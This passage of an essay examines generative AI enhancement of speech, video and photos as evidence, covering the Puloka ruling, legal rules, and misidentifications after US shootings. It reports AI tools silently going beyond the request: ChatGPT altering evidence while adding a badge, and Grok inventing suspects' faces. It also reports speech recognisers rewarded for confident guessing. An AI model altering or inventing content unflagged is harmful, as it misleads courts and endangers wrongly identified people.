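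In casework, that could make a transcription error look like independent evidence. If Whisper mistranscribes "sight" as "fight", the restorer may then produce a clear "fight". A reviewer who compared the transcript with the restored audio would find that they agree, although both contain the same guess. Shen and colleagues note that their tests penalise copied errors because they compare the result with the correct transcript. A reviewer who has no correct transcript can't make that comparison and would need to return to the original recording.

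Shen and colleagues also changed the listening test. Fifteen experienced listeners compared each restored clip with its noisy original and were told to treat a change in meaning or voice as hallucination. AuraSE's final version scored 3.74 out of 5, and PASE scored 3.33. The score also covers noise and distortion, so it does not show how often listeners noticed an invented word. Listeners could not have checked words that were unintelligible in the original.

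### Restored speech in court

None of these studies identifies a court case whose outcome depended on generatively restored speech. Most are engineering papers, however, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that no such case exists. Such a case could also be hard to find, because a party might describe the audio only as "enhanced", the word courts have long used for filtering.

Australia's existing test would give little protection if such audio were offered as evidence. A judge who asked whether the restored version sounded clearer would nearly always find that it did, and the jurors might hear no muffled or broken passages that would make them doubt the words.

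## AI-enhanced video in a murder trial

In March 2024, Judge Leroy McCullough of the King County Superior Court in Washington State excluded a video enhanced with generative AI from evidence in a triple murder trial, *State of Washington v. Puloka*. It was apparently the first ruling of its kind, according to KING 5's *Judge blocks use of AI-enhanced video*.

The case arose from a shooting that killed three people outside a sports bar in Des Moines, a suburb of Seattle, in September 2021. Joshua Puloka had got into a fight. According to Quimbee's *State v. Puloka*, his defence was that he had tried to calm things down, eventually fired in self-defence, and unintentionally killed his opponent and two bystanders.

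A witness had filmed about ten seconds of the shooting on an iPhone and shared the clip on Snapchat. It was blurry and low-resolution, so the defence hired a videographer, Brian Racherbaeumer, to improve it. He used Topaz Video AI, a commercial program that enlarges and sharpens footage, and then Adobe Premiere Pro, an ordinary editing program. He enhanced seven videos in all, and the defence planned to show the jury at least the iPhone clip.

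### What the two experts told the judge

Racherbaeumer testified that Topaz had given the objects in the video more definition and smoother edges than the fuzzy, blocky ones in the original. He had worked with video since 1993 and said he had no forensic training. According to Casebriefs' *State v. Puloka*, he did not know which videos Topaz's models were trained on or whether they used generative AI, and he agreed that the algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

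The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst. He had testified about 300 times in ten years, roughly half of them for the defence. He said each enhanced frame had about 16 times as many pixels as the original. Topaz had added information, removed some of the original information, and changed the shapes and colours of objects.

Topaz removed evidence of how the phone had compressed the video. To save space, a phone stores only some frames as complete pictures, called reference frames. A predictive frame reuses blocks from an earlier frame and stores corrections to them, and a bidirectional frame can also borrow from later frames. An analyst studying a man's hand needs to know which kind of frame she is viewing, because a reused block can make the hand seem still after it has moved. Fredericks said that nobody could do this analysis on the enhanced version. Topaz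 had also smoothed away the blocky patches that show viewers where little detail survives.

### Sixteen times as many pixels

The enlarged frame has sixteen times as many pixels, or four times as many in each direction. Suppose an object in someone's hand covers 6 by 3 pixels in the phone video, or 18 in all. In the enlarged frame it covers 24 by 12, or 288. The camera recorded at most 18 of those values, so the software computed at least 270. Some tools compute more, because they also change the pixels that the camera recorded.

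This count doesn't distinguish Topaz from the methods that Fredericks accepted, because bicubic interpolation to the same size also computes at least 15 of every 16 values. The important difference is how the software computes them.

Suppose two neighbouring pixels have brightness 40 and 120, and the tool must add three new ones between them. Linear interpolation makes them 60, 80 and 100, a smooth ramp. A generative tool trained to produce sharp edges might make them 40, 40 and 120, or 40, 120 and 120. Both look crisper than the ramp, but they put the edge in different places, and the two recorded pixels don't show which is right. Repeated along an object's outline, such differences can make it look longer, thinner or more like a gun.

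An enlargement method is inventing content, rather than interpolating, when the new pixel values depend on pictures other than the one being enlarged. If Topaz retrained its software on different footage, it could produce a different object from the same 18 pixels, while a bicubic enlargement would stay the same because it uses only the original picture.

Topaz's chief executive, Eric Yang, told Cizek in *Detail Versus Fidelity* that the company's models fall on a spectrum from cautious to creative. The more cautious models keep the existing pixels and infer new ones from the surrounding texture, without identifying objects such as faces or windows. The more creative ones may change the existing texture and generate detail based on what the picture appears to show. Yang said the cautious models give less detail but stay closer to the original. He also said that "whenever you upscale or restore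 anything, it's all generated pixels." Both kinds are generative by the test above, because they learn from pairs of full-size and shrunken images.

### Why nobody could test the process

Fredericks told the court that nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic enlargements can be reproduced in several approved programs, so an analyst who doubts an enlargement can make her own and compare them. Forensic video experts did not know Topaz's method, and none had reviewed it. In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers, Resch adds that Racherbaeumer could not produce logs or project files showing which settings he had used.

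Yang declined to describe Topaz's training data in any detail because it contains some of the company's "secret sauce". Topaz Labs' *End User License Agreement* (2025), which came out after the trial, forbids users from reverse-engineering the software and disclaims any warranty of accuracy.

Better records would have solved only part of the problem. With the same software version and settings, another analyst might have produced the same video, although Resch notes that some tools give different results each time because they start from random numbers. But producing the same object again would show only that the result was repeatable, not that it was accurate. To check its accuracy, an analyst would need to know what the man was holding.

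### The ruling

Washington courts use the Frye test, named after the 1923 case *Frye v. United States*. A party that offers evidence based on a new scientific technique must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. McCullough held that AI enhancement of this kind was a new technique, so the defence had to show general acceptance.

Filmmakers use Topaz widely, but Judge McCullough held that the relevant community for judging its acceptance was forensic video analysts, as Duane Morris' *Artificial . . . evidence?* explains. The defence had no scientific publications supporting the method for forensic use, no validation tests and no appellate decision from anywhere in the country approving it. McCullough found that forensic analysts had not peer-reviewed the tool, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it.

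He also excluded the video under Washington's rules on expert evidence and unfair prejudice. He said it used "opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". He expected that admitting it would lead to a "trial within a trial" about how the software worked.

A defence lawyer could fairly object that this choice of community gives the police profession a say in which tools a defendant may use. Fredericks relied partly on the forensic standards group SWGDE, whose members, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Washington Court Rejects Novel Use of AI-Enhanced Video in Trial*, represent law enforcement agencies. But filmmakers are poor judges of accuracy, because they choose the version that looks best and rarely care whether a sleeve has the right number of buttons. The ruling can also help defendants, and Resch's guide shows defence lawyers how to use it against prosecutors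 who offer enhanced video.

After the exclusion, a second defence expert could still base his testimony on the original clip, and both sides used the clip at trial. KING 5's *Man who killed 3 people outside Des Moines sports bar* reports that the jury convicted Puloka of eight felonies in early May 2024. On 21 June, McCullough sentenced him to life in prison without parole because this was his third strike under Washington law. Nobody can tell from the verdict whether admitting the enhanced version would have changed it.

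### Topaz's advice to its customers

Yang told Cizek that Topaz strongly advises against forensic and medical uses. As he recalled the Puloka case, the company told the defence team that it could not use the software "and eventually they didn't". In fact, the judge kept the video out. Yang also mistakenly thought the defence wanted to show that the police had the wrong man.

The company's 2025 licence describes the software as improving footage "without altering its substantive elements or creating new content", which is hard to reconcile with Yang's remark that all the pixels are generated. A lawyer who read only the licence might reasonably think the output safe to use in court.

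In *Using Topaz AI for Legal Video Work*, a discussion on Topaz's user forum, someone from a company that produces video for law firms wrote that the company had also used the software on several surveillance recordings over a few months. One showed a person tripping, and the enhanced version let viewers "clearly see what was tripped over". The writer believed that the program had only cleaned up the picture. But in an injury claim, the dispute may be entirely about what the person tripped over, and the software could have turned a dark smear into a cable or a crack.

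One reply, evidently written on the company's behalf, strongly recommended against any forensic or legal use. One user pointed out that if text is unreadable in the original but readable in the output, every word of it comes from the training data. Another had seen the program give a refrigerator the texture of skin, apparently because it misidentified some small printing as a tattoo.

### The argument that all video is processed

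The defence could have argued that jurors never see exactly what a camera captured, which is a better argument than Topaz's popularity with filmmakers. SWGDE acknowledges that televisions, monitors and phones rescale video to fit the screen, often without any notice, and that sharing a file can also resize it. The Puloka clip had been through Snapchat. If such a clip measures 1,280 by 720 pixels and fills a courtroom screen of 3,840 by 2,160, the screen shows nine pixels for every one in the file. At least eight of every nine are then computed, and because of compression, many values in the file were themselves predicted from other frames.

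This argument refutes any objection based only on the pixels being computed. It does not justify using Topaz, because the screen and the compression software work only from this recording and, unlike Topaz, cannot draw on other people's videos to supply a missing gun barrel. They can still mislead, for example by giving a hand a jagged outline or holding it still for several frames, but an analyst can trace such faults to a known cause by examining the file. SWGDE advises examiners to enlarge exhibits by a known method beforehand and to bring the original to court as well.

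Two versions of the argument are harder to answer. A moving camera samples slightly different points of a scene in each frame, so software that combines frames can recover some real detail that no single frame contains. Some of the detail Topaz added may have been real in this sense, but the defence would have needed to separate it from what the program guessed, and its expert could not explain how the program worked. Phones also increasingly use learned models to process pictures before saving them, so an "original" may itself contain some generated detail. As that becomes more common, courts will find it harder to treat the file from the phone as a neutral starting point.

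The defence might also have proposed showing jurors both versions and letting them decide how far to trust the enhanced one, but a clear picture shows viewers what to look for in a blurry one. In Fraser's experiment with the JonBenét Ramsey call, people were more likely to accept a suggested phrase when they heard the enhanced clip. Someone had to suggest the phrase in that audio experiment, whereas an enhanced video already shows viewers an interpretation of the original. A juror who has seen a sharp pistol in the enhanced frame may then see a pistol in the 18 original pixels and believe she has verified the enhancement.

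Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, suggested to KING 5 that courts treat such video as a visual aid, like an animated reconstruction of a road accident. Jurors would then at least know what kind of thing they were looking at. Resch points out that a visual aid must still fairly represent what it claims to show. Enhanced phone video is also harder to recognize as altered than an animation is, because it looks like a clearer recording of the real event.

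### Shrinking the result and comparing it

One way to check an enhanced frame is to shrink it to its original size and compare it with the recording. *PULSE* showed with faces that a picture can pass this test and still be wrong. Here the enhanced frame has 16 times as many pixels as the original, so the test has only one recorded pixel to compare with every 16 enhanced ones.

If we assume for simplicity that each recorded pixel is the average of the 16 that replace it, the check gives one equation for 16 unknown values. Fifteen of them can vary freely as long as the last one keeps the average the same. For a frame of 1,280 by 720 pixels, the check gives 921,600 equations for about 14.7 million unknown values.

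The check works better on large features. If the software moves the edge of a sleeve by three recorded pixels, the shrunken frame will no longer match the recorded one. Fredericks's testimony that objects had changed shape and colour suggests that the Puloka video might have failed the check in places. But people use enhancement to see details smaller than a recorded pixel, and the check can detect few errors at that scale.

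Compression weakens this check further. Topaz is meant partly to remove compression errors, so even a perfect result should not match the recording exactly. An examiner must therefore allow some difference, say 8 units of brightness per pixel. If the software changes one of the 16 new values from 100 to 200, the average rises by only 6.25, so the invented bright speck passes the check.

Examiners can also look for signs that a tool has invented content. Resch lists waxy skin, tattoos or logos that change shape from frame to frame, glasses that melt into a face, and sharp white teeth where the original showed a blurred, closed mouth. The absence of these signs proves little, since better tools leave fewer traces. An examiner could also run several of Topaz's 30 or more models on the same clip, but as with repeated audio restorations, matching results may reflect only the models' training.

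A more informative test would use scenes whose content is known. An examiner could use a good camera to film people holding phones, wallets and guns, reduce the footage to the quality of the disputed clip, enhance it and count how often the enhanced version shows the right object. Resch found no published forensic study that gives such error rates for consumer enhancement tools. A court could use such a study to judge how far to trust a tool on similar footage, but not to determine whether the tool showed the right object in the disputed clip.

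### Which rules apply to a genuine recording

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not the product of reliable methods, reliably applied to the facts. SWGDE's *Legal and Scientific Support Related to the Admissibility of Image Examinations* (2025) reproduces the rule and notes that most states have adopted it, some with changes.

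Federal courts and most states apply this requirement through the Daubert standard, named after a 1993 Supreme Court case, instead of Frye. Under Daubert, general acceptance is only one factor. A judge also considers whether the technique can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate and the standards that control its use. Resch argues that current consumer tools do badly on all of these. Still, if a developer published good error rates, its tool could in principle meet the Daubert standard before forensic analysts generally accepted it, which Frye would not allow.

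Rule 901 requires enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. For the original phone video, testimony from the person who filmed it can be enough. It would not be enough for an enhanced version offered as an accurate picture of the event, because the witness can't vouch for what the software added. The party would have to show that the process gives an accurate result, which is a method of authentication listed in Rule 901.

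The easiest way around both rules is to call the enhanced video a duplicate, which is generally as admissible as the original under Rule 1003. In *United States v. Fisher* (2022), a federal court in Montana admitted enhanced stills on this basis because they accurately reproduced the original. Resch advises lawyers to contest the label, since a video with invented detail does not accurately reproduce the original. He also warns them against arguing only that the original is the best evidence, because the other side will produce the original file and the judge may consider the objection resolved.

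In August 2025, the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707 for public comment. It would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine-generated evidence that a party offers without an expert, and could take effect in December 2027 at the earliest. The same committee also drafted a Rule 901(c) on suspected deepfakes but did not publish it with Rule 707. Under that draft, if a party produced enough evidence that generative AI had fabricated an item, the other side would have to show that the item was more likely than not authentic.

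| Rule | Genuine recording, enhanced with AI | Complete fake |
|---|---|---|
| 702 (expert testimony) | Covered if an expert presents or relies on it | Covered only if an expert relies on it |
| 901 (authenticity) | Covered, but a party may claim only that the clip came from the phone | Covered |
| 1001–1003 (originals and copies) | Covered if a party calls it a copy | Not the main safeguard |
| Proposed 707 (machine output without an expert) | Probably covered | Not its purpose |
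| Draft 901(c) (fabrication by AI) | Arguable, since the draft includes partial fabrication | Covered |

Much of the public debate concerns the last column. CU Boulder (2025) describes a case in Alameda County, California, in which the plaintiffs submitted a deepfake of a witness's testimony. The judge threw the case out and sanctioned them for intentionally submitting false evidence. In Puloka, the event was real, the phone video was genuine and the defence said openly that it had used AI, so a rule aimed at dishonest parties would hardly have applied. An Arizona ruling of September 2026 on an AI-generated video of a victim raises a different problem, because such a video is not presented as a clearer view of a recorded event.

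Puloka is a trial court decision, so it does not bind other courts. When Resch wrote in late 2025, no appellate court had reversed it, and he knew of no published American decision approving generatively enhanced video as trial evidence.

### What forensic standards require

SWGDE's written position is milder than the testimony in Puloka might suggest. Its resizing guide cautions about machine-learning methods in one short paragraph but does not ban them. The guide's advice on older methods is more specific. For a small object, such as a weapon in someone's hands, it suggests nearest-neighbour enlargement, which leaves the pixels visible as blocks and so shows viewers how little the camera recorded. It also recommends enlarging by whole multiples so that the software does not have to split recorded pixels.

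The group has been slow to address generative tools directly. In August 2026, the only title on SWGDE's list of current documents that mentioned artificial intelligence was an overview from January 2021. SWGDE's 2025 guide to admissibility defines enhancement as any deliberate alteration intended to improve an image's appearance, which would include both a contrast adjustment and a generated face. The guide lists three court decisions on enhancement, the latest from 2022, but not Puloka.

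Other standards are more useful here. ASTM's *E2825-18* (2018), a guide to forensic image processing, requires enough documentation for someone with comparable training to understand the steps and extract comparable information from the image. It also tells examiners to avoid artefacts that add misleading information. Racherbaeumer's video would have failed the documentation requirement because records were missing. A generative enhancement could be fully documented and still add misleading artefacts. For face images, NIST's 2026 guidance tells examiners to base any decision about a possible match on the original.

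All these rules depend on someone disclosing the enhancement. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* describes why police and prosecutors might not disclose it. If officers identify a suspect from an enhanced frame and report the identification as their own observation, the defence has less to challenge. The jury may then see only the original video, and no judge will hold a hearing on the software that led the police to the defendant.

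## Sharpened images of suspects and officers

A judge can exclude an enhanced video, but many enhanced pictures never reach a courtroom. Anyone with a phone can make one and post it within hours of an event, while police are still looking for witnesses. Four such pictures circulated in the United States between June 2025 and January 2026. A police department posted the first, a sheriff's office reposted the second, and social media users spread the other two.

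### A police badge and a redrawn photograph

On 29 June 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, posted a photograph of drugs and equipment from a house where they had arrested six people. Womack reports in *Maine PD apologizes after posting AI-edited drug bust photos on social media* that an officer had asked ChatGPT to add the department's badge. ChatGPT added it but also changed the evidence shown in the photograph. According to the Bangor Daily News, the words "Diablo" and "Suboxone" on the packaging became unreadable, some packages shrank and other items disappeared.

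Hundreds of people commented, and many pointed out the garbled text. On 1 July the department denied using AI to generate the picture. It suggested that the packaging was foreign or that its maker had used AI. It insisted that the first post showed what was "legitimately" seized, Daily Dot reported. The officer then showed a captain the original photograph, and they saw how it differed from the posted picture. The department deleted both posts, published the original and apologised the same day. Its chief later said it would stop posting pictures of evidence.

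The department's leaders had attributed the garbled text to the packaging itself, because illicit packaging often carries nonsense words. The explanation was plausible, and they could have checked it at any time by looking at the original image.

A generative model can redraw the whole picture, whereas an ordinary photo editor would have pasted the badge over a small area and left the other pixels alone. In *A Preliminary Study for GPT-4o on Image Restoration*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT's image model of the time on eight kinds of damaged photograph. The results looked attractive, but objects moved or changed in number, and a roadside tree vanished from one picture although nobody had asked to remove it.

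Yang and colleagues measured accuracy by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is 10 × log₁₀(255²/MSE) for ordinary images, where MSE is the mean squared error. In one example, the damaged photograph scored 21.58 decibels and GPT-4o's restoration scored 12.89, so the restoration had about 7.4 times the squared error. Some errors of this kind come from slight cropping or shifting, which misplaces many pixels without inventing anything.

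### Three pictures of blurred or masked people

After someone shot and killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university on 10 September 2025, the FBI released blurry pictures of a person of interest. He wore a cap and sunglasses, and only one of six pictures showed his face from the front. Social media users ran the pictures through AI tools. CBS News found that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, produced several altered versions, including one that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Utah, reposted.

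The office called the picture a "much clearer image of the suspect", and people shared the post more than 1,000 times. According to FOX 13 News' *Stop sharing fake, AI-generated photos of Charlie Kirk shooting suspect*, the picture included a wristwatch that appears in none of the FBI's photographs and showed a distorted flag on the man's shirt. The office later added a warning that the picture appeared to be AI-enhanced but declined to delete the post, saying that government agencies are discouraged from doing so.

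Police took a 22-year-old man into custody on 12 September. DW's *Fact check* (2025) describes how users then compared his booking photograph with the AI picture and cited differences in the ears, mouth and facial structure as evidence that police had the wrong person. Software had generated the face in the AI picture, so those differences could not show whether police had the right person.

On 7 January 2026, a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis. Users on X asked Grok to remove the agent's mask, and it filled in the covered part of his face, according to PolitiFact. By late that evening, an "unmasked" picture was circulating with the name Steve Grove. NHPR (2026) reported that the origin of the name was unclear and that angry users had targeted at least two men unconnected to the shooting.

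One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other was a gun-shop owner in Missouri whose Facebook page came under attack. Meta removed his personal account and rejected his appeal. The Star Tribune, NPR and others identified the agent as Jonathan Ross.

CP24's *Here's how AI enhanced photos created fake news surrounding the Minnesota shootings* says the picture contributed to the misidentification. The picture circulated with the wrong name, but there is no evidence that anyone came up with the name by recognising the face. The gun-shop owner pointed out that he had 20 inches of hair, so at least some of the people attacking him were probably going by the name alone. The picture may have done its harm by making an unsupported name look confirmed.

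On 24 January, immigration officers fatally shot Alex Pretti during a struggle in the same city. The next day, a user on X posted a sharpened still from a very blurry video. Thompson, in *Fact Check*, found that the image showed a kneeling agent with no head or hands. Another agent's hand, wearing a wedding band, appeared where his head should have been.

Even so, some viewers thought the picture showed a gun in Pretti's hand. Frame-by-frame review of the original videos established that another agent had already disarmed him by then. Other users tried to match the blurry footage to an official photograph of the confiscated weapon, but CP24 reports that their tools generated a sharp, detailed weapon that did not match the photograph.

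### Why a face is a hard case

Unlike a headless agent, a wrong face usually has no obvious fault. Nearly all faces share the same layout, so a model trained on enough of them learns what faces usually look like and can produce a convincing one from very little image detail.

*PULSE*, the 2020 program that found several different faces for one blurry picture, could turn an image of 16 by 16 pixels into one of 1,024 by 1,024, producing 4,096 pixels for each one recorded. In a test at a smaller size, 40 people rated its faces 3.60 out of 5 on average, against 3.74 for real photographs. When Menon and colleagues added heavy noise to the blurry input, the program still returned clean faces because its generator was built to produce only such faces. They warned that it makes "imaginary faces of people who do not exist" and is unsuitable for identification.

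The prior also affects the apparent race of the person in the sharpened image. Menon and colleagues cite an analysis in which 72.6 percent of the generator's faces were white and 10.1 percent were Black. If a blurry picture fitted a white face and a Black face equally well, a tool that drew faces in those proportions would return the white one about seven times as often.

An opaque mask removes even more information about the mouth than blur does. A blurry image still rules out some mouths, such as a wide-open one, but almost any mouth is equally consistent with a picture of a masked face. The software can use the visible eyes, skin and hair to guess what kind of mouth usually goes with them, but many people share those features.

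Newer restorers face the same limit. *IConFace* (2026) tries to overcome it by giving the software other photographs of the same person. This makes sense for a damaged family portrait, but with an unknown suspect, somebody must first decide whose photographs to supply. If police supply photographs of a man they already suspect, the restored face may resemble him whether or not he was the person on camera.

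### How often the identity survives

Researchers at the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil and their colleagues have measured how enhancement affects images of faces and number plates. *Robust Face Super-Resolution and Recognition Through Multi-Feature Aggregation in Diffusion Models* (dos Santos, Laroca and colleagues, 2026) tested faces by shrinking pictures to 16 by 16 pixels, restoring them with several tools and having a recognition program search for each person in a gallery of good photographs. *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios* (Nascimento, Lima and colleagues, 2025) used footage of vehicles far from a road camera and again close to it, so the researchers knew the correct characters on each plate.

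| Test | No enhancement | Weakest tool | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance faces: right person ranked first of 90 | 31.1% | 17.8% | 52.2% |
| Celebrity faces: right person ranked first of 500 | 11.8% | 19.8% | 59.6% |
| Plates: all seven characters right | 2.2% | 18.4% | 29.9% |
| Plates: at least five characters right | 20.1% | 67.4% | 77.1% |

GFPGAN, a face restorer from 2021, was the weakest tool in both face tests. It helped on the celebrity faces, but on the surveillance faces it made the search much worse than no enhancement. Its surveillance pictures still scored closer to the true ones than the blurry versions did on a standard measure of visual similarity. An investigator therefore can't tell whether a tool will help with one kind of picture from its record on another kind, or from how good the result looks.

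The best tool combined several pictures of the same person, which gave it real additional information. It still ranked the wrong person first for nearly half of the surveillance faces. The gallery held only 90 people and always included the right one, but in a police search, the right person may be missing from the gallery.

Milder damage is much less of a problem. *LAFR* (2025) tested restoration tools on pictures reduced fourfold. A recognition program matched between 77.6 and 95.3 percent of the restored faces to the originals, depending on the tool, with GFPGAN scoring highest. This was an easier test, because the program compared each restored face with the photograph it came from. GFPGAN's developers had also trained it to preserve the features that this kind of program uses.

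Every tool helped with number plates, but the best one still got at least one character wrong on about 70 percent of them. It turned a W into a K, and a B into an R or an H. Taking a majority vote on each character across five enhanced frames raised the share of fully correct plates from 29.9 to 42.3 percent. Tests on artificially blurred plates can greatly overstate a tool's accuracy. One tool scored 93.9 percent in such a test but 19.6 percent on these real recordings.

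More recent systems read plates better. *ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winning team correctly read 82.13 percent of 3,000 plates, using five poor frames of each. The earlier figure of 42.3 percent came from different recordings, so the comparison is only rough. The winner's average confidence was just 6.67 percentage points lower for wrong readings than for right ones, so confidence scores may not help an investigator much in spotting the 17.87 percent that were wrong.

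The third-placed team scored 80.17 percent without a separate enhancement step. Its software read the plates directly from the poor frames and combined the results. This method can still misread a character, but it doesn't produce a sharp picture in which the wrong character looks as if the camera had recorded it.

### Using an enhanced picture only as a lead

The case for using enhanced pictures as leads is strongest for number plates. Older Brazilian plates have three letters and four digits, which allows 26³ × 10⁴, or about 176 million, combinations. Suppose an enhanced plate gives a reading with at least five of the seven characters right, but nobody knows which ones. Only 5,173 combinations differ from that reading in at most two places. Police could check which of them belong to registered vehicles of the right make and colour, as Nascimento and colleagues suggest. If the true plate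 is not among the 5,173, the lead fails, but police can discard it. The evidence against a driver would come from elsewhere.

An enhanced face is a poorer lead because it doesn't yield a definite list to check. It may still prompt a useful tip if the original image was only mildly damaged. But Jim Bueermann, a former California police chief, told FOX 13 News that such pictures would bring the FBI false information and waste its resources. He also expected that some people who knew the real suspect might not call because the suspect didn't look like the widely shared picture.

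Bueermann rejected the comparison with a police sketch. Viewers expect a sketch to be approximate, and its details come from somebody who saw the person, not from photographs of other people.

A face-recognition search can then match an invented face to a real person, who becomes a suspect. The program returns the people in its database who most resemble the picture. If one person in 100,000 closely resembles the invented face, a database of a million people will contain about ten such people, even if the person on camera isn't in it. An investigator who compares the top candidate with the enhanced picture will see a strong likeness, but the search selected the candidate for that likeness, so it adds no evidence. To avoid counting it twice, the investigator would have to compare the candidate with the original recording and look for evidence that doesn't depend on the candidate's face, such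 as where his phone was.

Witnesses can carry the same error into an investigation. Suppose a woman glimpses a man running past and that evening sees a sharpened picture of him online. She may later remember the jaw or wristwatch in the picture as something she saw in the street, much as listeners heard words in the Bain call after somebody suggested them. If she then picks a man with that jaw out of a line-up, her choice will look like independent support for the picture. The experiments on the Bain call tested hearing rather than memory for faces, so they don't show how often this happens. Police can reduce the risk by taking her description before showing her any pictures and by asking which ones she has already seen.

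## Training tools to mark what they cannot make out

A reader who sees "[unintelligible]" in a transcript knows which part of the recording to check. Speech recognisers rarely produce this marker, partly because developers train and score them in ways that reward guessing.

### Why word error rate rewards guessing

Suppose a speaker says "He put the gun in the car" and a slamming door covers "gun". A recogniser that leaves the word out makes one deletion in seven words, for a word error rate (WER) of 14.3 percent. If it writes "gum", it makes one substitution and gets the same score. If it writes "gun", its WER is zero. On average, a guess that is right with probability p adds 1 − p errors, while an omission always adds one, so even a guess with a 5 percent chance of being right scores better than a gap.

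WER does penalize some guesses more than blanks. A guess that is longer than the speech it replaces adds insertions. When nobody is speaking, any word counts as an error and an empty output is correct, so WER discourages invention during silence. But that penalty rarely applies in test collections trimmed to the speech. And when evaluators exclude the spans that people could not make out, as Harrington and colleagues did with their British recordings, guesses in those spans do not affect the score.

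Marking a word as unintelligible scores no better than omitting it, because common scoring software deletes the mark. WhisperNormalizer, a library that applies the scoring rules from the original Whisper paper, removes any phrase in square brackets or parentheses before errors are counted. The code for Hugging Face's Open ASR Leaderboard, a public ranking of recognisers, does the same, as does Debian's *basic.py*. "He put the [unintelligible] in the car" becomes "He put the in the car", with a word error rate (WER) of 14.3 percent. A developer who trained a recogniser to use marks would gain nothing in such a ranking, and the recogniser would score slightly worse whenever a mark replaced a correct guess.

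Chatbot developers have a similar problem. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed ten influential evaluations of language models and found only one that gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty.

The same incentive can enter training. In reinforcement learning, a recogniser produces several transcripts of a recording, and the training program adjusts it towards those with the highest reward. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded in Sound*, argue that a reward based only on WER lets the recogniser guess from language patterns, because it never compares the words with the audio. Such a reward still helped in their own baseline, where it reduced the words that Qwen2-Audio, a speech model built on a language model, inserted into transcripts of distant-microphone meeting recordings from 13.9 to 5.75 per 100 reference words. Inserted words count as errors, so the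 training discouraged them, but it gave the model no reason to leave a doubtful word blank.

### When a mark is better than a word

Marking is worthwhile only if the score penalises a mark less than a wrong word. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong word, c for a mark and 0 for a right word. If a word has probability p of being right, the average penalty for writing it is 1 − p, so the recogniser should write it only when p is greater than 1 − c. WER in effect sets c at 1, which gives a threshold of zero. If c is 0.1, the threshold is 0.9.

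A c of 0.1 means that one wrong word does as much harm as ten marks. The people who transcribed Chicago police radio marked anything they were less than 50 percent sure of, which corresponds to a c of 0.5. That threshold may be suitable for searching radio traffic, but a transcript for a jury probably needs a stricter one, at least for names, numbers and words such as "gun".

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *RAS*, used people's preferences to compare the harm of a placeholder with that of a wrong word. They showed 42 participants the correct transcript of a medical or meeting recording beside two simulated machine transcripts. One contained recognition errors. The other replaced those errors, and a few correct words, with placeholders. The participants chose which of the two they considered more reliable. From 980 such judgements, the researchers estimated that a placeholder was about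 0.51 times as bad as a wrong word.

Their score, RAS, also adds a point for each right word, which greatly lowers the threshold for writing a word instead of marking it. If a word has probability p of being right, writing it scores p − (1 − p) on average, and marking it scores −0.51. Writing therefore scores better whenever p exceeds about 0.25, even if the word is wrong nearly three times in four. Even with no penalty for marking, the threshold would be only 0.5. Raising it to 0.9 without changing the other terms would require a penalty of about 14 points for a wrong word, instead of one. A developer who wants cautious transcripts for court could keep the method but would have to change the penalties.

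A high threshold can also let through a phrase that comes entirely from the prior. A phrase with a prior probability of 0.91 would pass a threshold of 0.9 with no support from the recording. A tool used to transcribe evidence could therefore also require the audio to raise the odds of the phrase. If the audio raised the probability from 0.9 to 0.98, the odds would go from 9 to 49, more than a fivefold increase, which would be some reason to print the phrase.

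### Calibration and confident inventions

The threshold is useful only if the recogniser's confidence scores can be trusted. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the recogniser is right, so that 80 percent of words scored 0.8 are correct. Developers often measure the mismatch as expected calibration error. They sort the words into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of correct words. They average these gaps, giving more weight to bands with more words.

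Suppose a recogniser assigns a confidence of 0.95 to 60 words and gets 57 right. Its accuracy is also 0.95, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is zero. It assigns a confidence of 0.8 to another 40 words and gets only 20 right, a gap of 0.3. The expected calibration error weights each gap by its share of the words, which gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 0.12.

In *Identifying and Calibrating Overconfidence in Noisy Speech Recognition*, Huo, Zhang and Tang (2025) tested a medium-sized English version of Whisper on 400 sentences, each at 29 levels of noise. Its word error rate began to rise quickly once the noise was louder than the speech. Calibration worsened only at somewhat higher noise levels, so until then low confidence still gave some warning of errors. In the heaviest noise, 11.1 percent of all tokens were wrong despite a confidence above 0.7. The researchers had already removed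 obvious hallucinations, so these errors were mostly less conspicuous.

They then trained a small add-on program to find tokens that were probably overconfident and lower their confidence by temperature scaling. This divides the model's raw scores by a number above 1, which brings the probabilities closer together. If one word has a probability of 0.9 and the only alternative has 0.1, dividing the scores by 2 changes the odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, and the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The correction reduced the expected calibration error from 0.086 to 0.036 and the share of confidently wrong tokens from 11.1 to 6.6 percent.

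Calibration hardly improved the separation of right tokens from wrong ones. Huo and colleagues measured this by the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the cut-off where the share of wrong tokens accepted equals the share of right tokens rejected. It fell from 28.8 to 27.8 percent, and was about 25 percent even in mild noise. Calibrated scores can show that a group of words is only 60 percent reliable, but they may not identify which words are wrong.

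A hallucination can get a high confidence score because each token's score depends partly on the text before it, as in the "Thank you for watching!" example.

Generating several outputs and checking whether they differ does not always help either. *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2-Audio on recordings of people reading aloud, using 235 questions that the recordings did not answer. The model still answered 69.8 percent of them when told that it could say it didn't know. The researchers also generated ten responses to each question. All ten got the same verdict for 92 percent of the questions, because the model invented the same answer each time. A measure of disagreement between the responses was no better than chance at predicting which questions the model would answer anyway.

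### Signals inside the recogniser

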